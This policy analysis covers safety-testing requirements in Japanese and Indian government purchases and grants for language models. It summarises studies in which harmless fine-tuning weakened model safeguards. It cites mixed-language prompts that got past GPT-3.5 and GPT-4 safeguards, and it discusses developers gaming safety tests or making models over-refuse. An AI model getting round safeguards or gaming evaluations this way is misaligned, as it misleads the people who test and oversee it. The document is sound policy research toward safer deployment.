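The checklist suggests evidence for each item. For harmful output, a supplier might show how the system responds to test questions about cyberattacks or about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For verifiability, it might provide a model card. Suppliers can propose other methods. The checklist sets no minimum score, and officials may drop a default requirement that does not suit the project, such as limits on harmful output in a tool that only searches internal documents.

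The duty to identify the model, one of a group of requirements that help ministries change suppliers, covers only the model in use and not the one it was built on. Rakuten could apparently satisfy it by writing "Rakuten AI 3.0". But under the guideline, officials should also obtain information about the model's characteristics and, within reason, its training data and methods, so an alert official could ask about DeepSeek.

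The guideline repeats a 2025 warning about DeepSeek and similar services, and tells ministries to get advice from the national cybersecurity office before using them. The stated concern is that foreign authorities could censor or seize data on servers abroad. A model derived from DeepSeek and run on a server in Japan would avoid that problem but could still have all of the original model's weaknesses.

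Before launch, ministry officials must themselves test the system on realistic scenarios, and the guideline gives red-teaming as one possible method. The 2026 version also requires them to recheck quality, bias and security after a major model update or a large amount of further training, before users get the updated system. GENIAC's published terms contain no such rule.

### AI for Japanese schools

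The education ministry wanted developers to build AI services for schools and try them out there. It hired Deloitte Tohmatsu Consulting to run the programme, and the firm issued the call for proposals on 28 May 2025. The plan was for three or four projects, each worth about 20 to 50 million yen, to finish by the end of February 2026.

Any service that developers brought into schools had to comply with the ministry's guidelines on generative AI, information security and educational data. For safety, the call told developers to "refer to" documents such as the AI Guidelines for Business and Japan AISI's evaluation guide. Both verbs appear in the same sentence, so the difference is surely deliberate. "Refer to" requires developers at most to consult the documents, so a developer who read the evaluation guide but ran none of its tests would have complied.

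Other parts of the call had more force. Applicants had to discuss ethics and privacy in their proposals, and the call suggested filtering the output and monitoring logs to keep pupils' use appropriate. Safety was not among the selection criteria, but once Deloitte had signed a contract, the developer also had to follow its own proposal, including any filter it had promised. Deloitte could cancel the contract if the developer changed the project without permission.

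The funding terms also suited safety work better than GENIAC's do. Developers could charge staff wages, including testers' wages, to the project. Deloitte normally paid only after the work was complete and could inspect the project on site. The ministry could therefore have enforced a test, but it did not specify one.

### The Indian Navy's model

The Navy published its request through iDEX, a defence ministry programme that supports start-ups and small companies. The round closed on 4 May 2026, according to iDEX's *DISC 14*. The Defence Innovation Organisation's *DISC 14 Problem Statements* lists 82 challenges in the round, 24 of them from the Navy.

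The challenge text asks for a "fully sovereign" model that handles text, images, sound and sensor readings. The developer must deliver it in three forms:

- compressed versions for office work on ordinary computers
- a full-size version for demanding tasks on specialised chips
- small fine-tuned versions for equipment in the field, with uses that include autonomous operations and coordinating swarms

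The Navy asked for guardrails, evaluation and red-teaming, along with the training software, the user interface and a link to its documents. A developer that left out red-teaming would not have completed the work. These requirements are firmer than the vague "best practices" in IndiaAI's call.

The text does not specify who should do the red-teaming, what they should look for or what result would be good enough. It includes no acceptance procedure, although a contract could add one. The three forms would need separate tests, because a wrong answer in an office is a very different failure from a wrong instruction to a swarm.

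The Navy has no express rule on foreign base models. It wants exclusive ownership of the weights, the code and all training data, and a developer who started from Qwen could not hand over Alibaba's data. But a strict reading would also exclude ordinary web pages, which nobody can sell to the Navy exclusively. The Navy may want to own only what the developer produces, in which case a foreign base might be acceptable. The developer would probably have to disclose the base in any case, because the Navy requires a supply chain it can audit.

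The Navy is only partly a customer. iDEX's *A Runway for Innovations* describes the money as a grant of up to 15 million rupees, far less than BharatGen's 9.9 billion. The IndiaAI Mission supplies the expensive part, computing. The Navy says this computing is free for Indian companies building sovereign models, which supports the report of a 100 per cent subsidy over the official figure of 40 per cent.

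### Why would a buyer ask for more?

The obvious explanation is that a government buying a model has to deal with its faults, while one funding a model mainly wants a new industry. If an official publicly cites a non-existent treaty generated by GENAI, the government is embarrassed, whereas a customer misled by a subsidised start-up's chatbot complains to the start-up.

Some of the evidence supports the idea that governments ask for more when they are the customer. The winner of the Indian Navy's challenge would train on chips from the same programme that funds Sarvam and BharatGen, yet only the Navy's terms mention red-teaming. In Japan, Preferred Networks won GENIAC support in 2025 and 2026 under scoring tables that do not mention safety tests, but it had to provide safety results when it offered the Digital Agency a model.

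Government buyers also have industrial aims. The Digital Agency wants to create steady demand for Japanese AI and encourage private investment, and the procurement guideline lists industrial competitiveness among its aims. Funders also spend money on safety. In the GENIAC PRIZE, NEDO offered 70 million yen for the best work on reducing AI risks, compared with 50 million for the best AI agent in manufacturing or customer service.

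The schools call also fits this explanation poorly. Its safety terms were weak, even though children would use the products and the education ministry would answer for any scandal.

Perhaps deployed systems are easier to test. An official who buys a chatbot for tax questions knows who will use it and which mistakes matter, whereas a general model could be put to any use. The procurement guideline partly supports this. Its contract advice warns that a supplier may be unable to guarantee the quality of a model's output, because so much depends on the training data and the underlying model. It suggests asking for help with improvements instead, and reserving firm guarantees for parts such as the user interface and filters.

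This can explain why a funder would hesitate to set a pass mark, but not why it would require no test at all, since the Digital Agency did test general models, with 50 questions and a video link or something like it. NEDO could do the same for its language-model projects at very little cost.

Timing probably matters more. The Digital Agency was choosing among finished models, while NEDO chooses among plans and has no model to test when it scores them. The schools call also came before the products existed, and it too was vague. The Navy's model does not exist yet either, but the Navy made red-teaming part of the work. Timing therefore explains why a funder does not test models at selection, but not why it does not require testing later. All of these explanations are uncertain because there are so few cases, all from two countries.

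### What purchase rules miss

Purchase rules do not apply to a model that the state funds but never uses. Rakuten AI 3.0 was not among the seven models the Digital Agency selected, so the agency's published choices provide no evidence about the model's safety. Anyone can still download it. The guideline would apply only if a ministry wanted to use the model, and then only to the ministry's own system.

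Even when a ministry buys a model, its tests may not help other users much, because it tests the model with its own filters and access controls in place. The Digital Agency plans to publish a summary of its trial, which could help outsiders if it includes each model's results on harmful output. The selection slides contain no such results, and the companies have promised to keep the test questions secret.

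A buyer's main sanction is to refuse the model, which also affects only its own purchase. If a model had given the Digital Agency instructions for buying cannabis, the agency could have kept it out of GENAI, but the developer could still have released the weights to everyone else.

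## Would making safety testing a condition of funding work?

A testing condition would probably work for the modest purpose of finding out whether publicly funded training has made a model more likely to do harm, and telling its users. Recent experiments show that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, and a test would cost little compared with a typical grant. The condition would do much less about dangers already in the base model, and would not apply to developers who take no public money.

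### What harmless training data can do

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models, as many grantees do, but on a small scale. They used small versions of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that their makers had already trained to follow instructions. They had another language model write 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, checked that none involved anything harmful, and translated them into eight languages, including Hindi and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned each model on one language at a time and gave it 440 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on building a bomb, in English and in the language it had been fine-tuned on. They tested 357 models in all.

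The table gives the share of harmful requests that some of the smallest models complied with.

| Model | Language of new training | English requests, before and after | Requests in that language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
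| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Gemma became far more compliant with harmful requests. Training on the English data had a similar effect (65.5 per cent), so the damage doesn't require a new language, although other languages usually produced bigger changes. Llama's Hindi version got worse in English and better in Hindi. After training, Qwen complied less often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the team suspects that this very small model was simply breaking down.

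Models with 3 to 4 billion parameters changed less. But the larger Gemma generally became more cautious in English after training in other languages, while the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. An official who saw only the English scores could easily have concluded that the training had made Gemma safer.

Hawkins and colleagues also found no consistent link between changes in a model's safety and changes in its score on a general knowledge test. The capability benchmarks in GENIAC's scoring tables would therefore probably not reveal a drop in safety.

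Most state-funded models are larger than the ones tested, although one of Asilla's will have only 4 billion parameters. The team also chose training settings that let each example change the model a lot. Gentler settings reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. With them, Gemma's Hindi version complied with 44.8 per cent of the English requests, instead of 76.8 per cent. The team did not try to repair the models afterwards, which a careful grantee would do.

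Other work also suggests that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to attack after training on mathematics problems, short film reviews or computer code. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this weakening as a property of fine-tuning itself, not only of bad data. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes an experiment in which harmless training on new or even invented languages weakened safeguards.

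Merging a model with its original, as AI Singapore does, may be only a partial remedy. *BYOL* (2026), a study of adapting models to smaller languages, found that merging helped preserve a model's behaviour on bias and toxicity in English but was unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

A developer who discovers a loss of safety before release can still address it. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this loss as a kind of forgetting and tests training methods meant to prevent it. A condition has to take effect before release because afterward nobody can recall the weights, and the funder has usually paid most of the money.

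### Time and money

A month of testing at the end of a six-month GENIAC project would be a serious loss of development time, but much of the work can happen earlier. The team can run the test questions on the base model in the first weeks, while still collecting data, and on its own model at the end. Running a few hundred questions automatically should take hours or days. Red-teaming takes longer because people have to invent the attacks, and the developer then needs time to fix the problems they find. NEDO could allow an extra month for this, since it already gives some projects that build models from scratch up to a year.

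A harder problem for small companies is knowing what to test. Citadel AI, which worked on a safety research project for NEDO, interviewed 28 companies that were ahead of others in using generative AI. Even these typically had only one small team for AI governance. They could not realistically do all the technical checks by hand, and they did not know how much testing was enough. A start-up with ten engineers would be worse off. If NEDO only told it to "test for safety", the start-up might spend a lot of money on the wrong tests, so NEDO should choose the core tests.

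A company's cost for safety testing depends heavily on GENIAC's rules. If an outside firm charged 15 million yen for red-teaming (an invented but plausible figure) and NEDO accepted the fee as outsourcing, the subsidy would cover two-thirds of it for a small company but none of it for a large one.

| Who tests, and for whom | NEDO pays | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm, for a small company | 10 million yen | 5 million yen |
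| Outside firm, for a large company | Nothing | 15 million yen |
| University, as joint research with a small company | 15 million yen | Nothing |

The last row relies on NEDO's full funding of joint research with universities. The company would have to include the work in its grant application, and outsourced work and joint research together must normally stay below half of eligible costs. NEDO would also have to agree that red-teaming counts as research. A large company probably couldn't use this route to fund the testers' time, because the limits on what it can charge also apply to joint research.

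Giving large companies less money makes sense, but the rules also give them less reason to hire an outside tester. If NEDO made red-teaming an eligible cost for large companies at the usual rate of one half, a large company would pay 7.5 million yen.

These sums are all small next to the grants. The full price of the test is 2.5 per cent of the average grant, which is about 600 million yen. Testing all 16 projects would cost 240 million yen, although several of them, such as the DNA model, would need something other than a chatbot test.

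### Would the tests find anything?

A badly chosen test could do harm by making people confident in an unsafe model. The larger Gemma is an example of how this might happen with a test in English. Translating the questions helps, but a translated American test leaves out local prejudices and crimes. *BYOL* recommends adding new material written by people in the communities concerned. Japan will have such a test if the JAI-Trust volunteers finish on time. For Khmer or Lao, a funder would probably have to pay for one.

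People also mix languages, which few tests cover. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites an experiment in which mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in 67 per cent of cases and those of GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But millions of Indians and Singaporeans write this way without meaning to attack a model, so tests for their national models should include mixed-language prompts.

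Box-ticking is the most serious objection, in part because the funder can cause it. If NEDO published the questions and set a pass mark, a developer could train for the test or make the model refuse nearly everything. The small Qwen model would have looked like a success in Hindi because its compliance fell from 42.3 to 4.8 per cent, but it was probably getting worse at answering. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for the test, and including harmless requests exposes a model that refuses nearly everything.

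A developer might also do the minimum and hand in a long document that nobody reads, as happens with many grant conditions. However, comparative scores are harder to pad than a description of the developer's commitment to safety. If the model has open weights, outsiders can also repeat the tests, which gives the developer a reason to report honestly.

### Dangers a condition would not remove

The choice of base model can matter more than anything the grantee does afterwards. Before any new training, the smallest Qwen complied with 83.2 per cent of the harmful English requests and the smallest Gemma with 30.2 per cent, a bigger gap than any change in the table. Most of the dangerous knowledge also comes from the base model, so a funding condition would hardly hinder a criminal who reads English, because he can download the base model directly.

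The grantee chooses the base model, usually from several, and testing the candidates before adaptation would show which were already unsafe in Japanese or Hindi. Adaptation adds danger when it makes a model fluent in a language that the original barely handled, as SEA-LION did for Tamil. It also brings new users, and a testing condition would best protect the ones who will trust the model because their government paid for it.

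Some developers might turn down public money to avoid the test, but a start-up that would pay 5 million yen for the test and receive hundreds of millions would have little reason to. GENIAC applicants already accept rules on exports, trade secrets and employees' departures, which look more burdensome than a test. A condition that let NEDO forbid a release would be a bigger deterrent, especially to a company like Rakuten that could pay for the work itself.

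A funding condition would not cover the many developers who never apply, or any other models a grantee offers alongside the funded one, as Sarvam does with Chinese models. Only a general law could cover those. But being unable to test every model would be a poor reason for a state not to test the ones it funds.

### Paying for safety separately

A government can pay other people to work on safety instead of imposing a duty on model developers. India does this with its call for a stress-testing tool. Japan has tried it in several ways and has spent more than India.

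The largest effort was the safety category of the GENIAC-PRIZE. According to NEDO, the prize money for all categories totaled about 800 million yen. Contestants had to identify a risk of generative AI and build something that reduced it. In the final round they needed a working product that the judges or other specialists could test. The judges considered how serious the risk was, how well the product performed, whether the contestant had evaluated it properly and how much the contestant would publish. NEDO's *「GENIAC-PRIZE」 受賞者一覧* lists the winners.

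| Winner | Prize | Product |
|---|---|---|
| NTT West | 70 million yen | Protection for the authenticity of voices and other content, and for the rights in them |
| NTT Docomo Business | 50 million yen | A filter for Japanese text, called chakoshi |
| Trend Micro | 30 million yen | Protection against AI agents running tools they should not |
| Another Star | 10 million yen | Open-source platform that connects AI agents securely |
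| IPconnect | 10 million yen | Checks on copyright risks in generated images |
| Layer8 | 10 million yen | Benchmark for AI-driven cyberattacks, and an automatic defence |

The safety prizes came to 215 million yen, including seven trial-round awards of 5 million yen each. The same money would have paid for 14 of the red-teaming exercises in the example above.

These are useful products, and a contest can turn up ideas no official would have thought to specify. But they mostly protect a finished service from the outside, and the winning entry deals with misuse of people's voices, which is a different problem from a language model that no longer refuses harmful requests. None of the winners is among the 16 companies that GENIAC chose to fund in June 2026.

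NEDO could have connected the contest's safety category with the models it funds, as it did in another category. Contestants building AI agents for factories and customer service had to build and test a version with a Japanese model, and to explain in writing if they then preferred a foreign one. NEDO did not require contestants in the safety category to use a Japanese model. Requiring each safety product to be tested on at least one GENIAC model would have produced several independent tests at no extra cost.

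Much of what the contestants learned may also stay private. NEDO (2025) planned in principle to publish entries but let applicants limit what was published, and the results catalogue includes safety entries only from contestants who wanted to appear. NEDO's (2026) flyer for the next contest advertises one competition on labour shortages in essential services and another in which students build models for robots, but it doesn't list a safety category.

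GENIAC also supports safety directly through FinGuard, Elith's filter for financial firms. Elith designed it to work with any language model, so other grantees could use it. Sherpa & Company, which won support in the same round for a model that reads financial reports, is an obvious candidate, but neither company's summary in NEDO's project list mentions such a plan. Even if Sherpa used it, FinGuard, like SEA-Guard, would leave the underlying model unchanged.

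AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"* describes the third effort, a research project that AIST led from April 2025 to March 2026. According to Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026), a summary of the press release, the partners published their guidelines and evaluation methods on 28 May. These cover quality management for models that handle several media, practical advice on generative AI, and safety evaluation in health care and daily life.

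AIST wrote the guideline on multimodal models for NEDO. Its preface leaves companies free to decide whether to adopt it, and it is aimed at companies that build systems with generative AI. Yutaka Oiwa, who led the project for NEDO, said in May that the base model does not match the builder's specification, so the builder adds guardrails that do. This is practical advice for a bank that has bought a model, but a GENIAC grantee is making the model that the bank will buy. If everyone treats the model as given, nobody has to check how the new training changed it.

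There is no published evidence that GENIAC's model developers have adopted any of these results. It may be too early to expect any, since applications for the 2026 round closed on 19 March, five days before the awards ceremony and more than two months before the partners announced the guidelines. The projects run until at least the end of the year, so some developers may still use the filters, though the published funding terms give them no reason to.

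NEDO's plan for 2025 included safety testing of a Japanese medical language model, which is closer to what a funder needs than the rest of the safety research. The state can evidently pay for tests of a particular model as a separate job. If NEDO also hired the testers for GENIAC, small companies would not have to pay for testing and no developer could choose a lenient tester. NEDO would still need a condition in the award requiring developers to hand over their models in time.

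### The European Union's threshold

The EU has had to decide when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. Its AI Act mainly requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document the model and respect copyright. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones, must also carry out adversarial testing.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), those who modify a model become providers if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change if the new training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Its *General FAQ* still gave this figure in April 2026. The FAQ adds that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold and that a modifier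 who exceeds it has duties only for the modification.

A modifier often can't find out how much computing the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that it can then use a fixed threshold. Freshfields, another law firm, puts this threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

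These thresholds can be applied to a typical GENIAC project. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Asilla's larger model has 27 billion parameters, and ONESTRUCTION plans to train its model on 30 to 80 billion tokens. A project that combined the larger of these figures would need

6 × 27 billion × 80 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations.

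The lower fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²², so this project would reach 39 per cent of it. It would exceed the threshold at roughly 206 billion tokens.

The main test is much harder to meet. Since the original and the adapted model have the same number of parameters, the comparison depends only on how many tokens each was trained on. Eighty billion tokens would exceed a third only if the developer had trained the original on fewer than 240 billion, and developers usually train current models on trillions. AI Singapore's adaptation of a large Llama model was far below a third.

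Sakana AI's trillion-parameter project is a less clear case. Models of that size normally use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one uses 40 billion, as Rakuten AI 3.0 does, Sakana AI would pass the lower fixed threshold after training on about 140 billion tokens. The threshold would be a hundred times higher if the base model has systemic risk. The company could also avoid the fixed thresholds by using published figures to estimate the computing used to train the base model.

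The rule therefore exempts nearly all the adaptations that Asian governments pay for, even if their developers offer them in Europe. It is also a poor guide to which models need testing. Hawkins and colleagues more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests by training it on 1,000 examples, which probably took less than a millionth of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission was deciding who should carry a provider's legal duties, and a high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork. A funder has a different aim and already knows who its grantees are, so it doesn't need a threshold. Japan's business guidelines, which treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, suit a funder better.

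### What a workable condition would contain

The grantee would publicly name the base model, its exact version and licence, and any other model it merged in or used as a teacher. AI Singapore already puts most of this in its model cards. A developer that trains from scratch would say so instead. The funder should state that it allows foreign base models.

The grantee, or a tester hired by the funder, would put the same questions to the base model and the finished model, with the same settings. The questions should be in English, in every language the project is meant to improve, and in the mixtures of these languages that people use. They should include harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses too much, and some questions the developer has never seen. A few days of red-teaming by people who speak the language would find problems that a fixed list of questions misses.

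Some projects need a different comparison. The base of ThaiLLM's smaller model probably refused few requests to begin with, so that project could compare a finished assistant built on its model with Alibaba's own assistant. A developer that trains a model from scratch could compare it with a well-known open model of similar size. A company that studies tumour tissue could explain how its model might cause harm and propose a suitable test.

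A report on the safety tests should be published no later than the model. It should give the scores for each language, name the tester and list the subjects that nobody tested, but it can leave out prompts that still work as attacks. It has to cover the version that the developer releases, because a developer could otherwise test one version, fine-tune it again with private money and release the new version instead.

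The funder could hold back the last 5 per cent of the grant until the safety test report is published. For an average GENIAC project, that would be about 30 million yen, twice the price of the test in the example. The funder should release the money for a complete and honest report even if the scores are bad. If payment depended on the scores, developers would look for easy tests or train their models to refuse too many requests.

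A very bad test result needs a separate rule. If the trained model complies with far more harmful requests than its base model did, the award could require the developer to repair it or justify releasing it. The funder would have to set the threshold for that increase in the agreement before training begins, when neither side knows the result.
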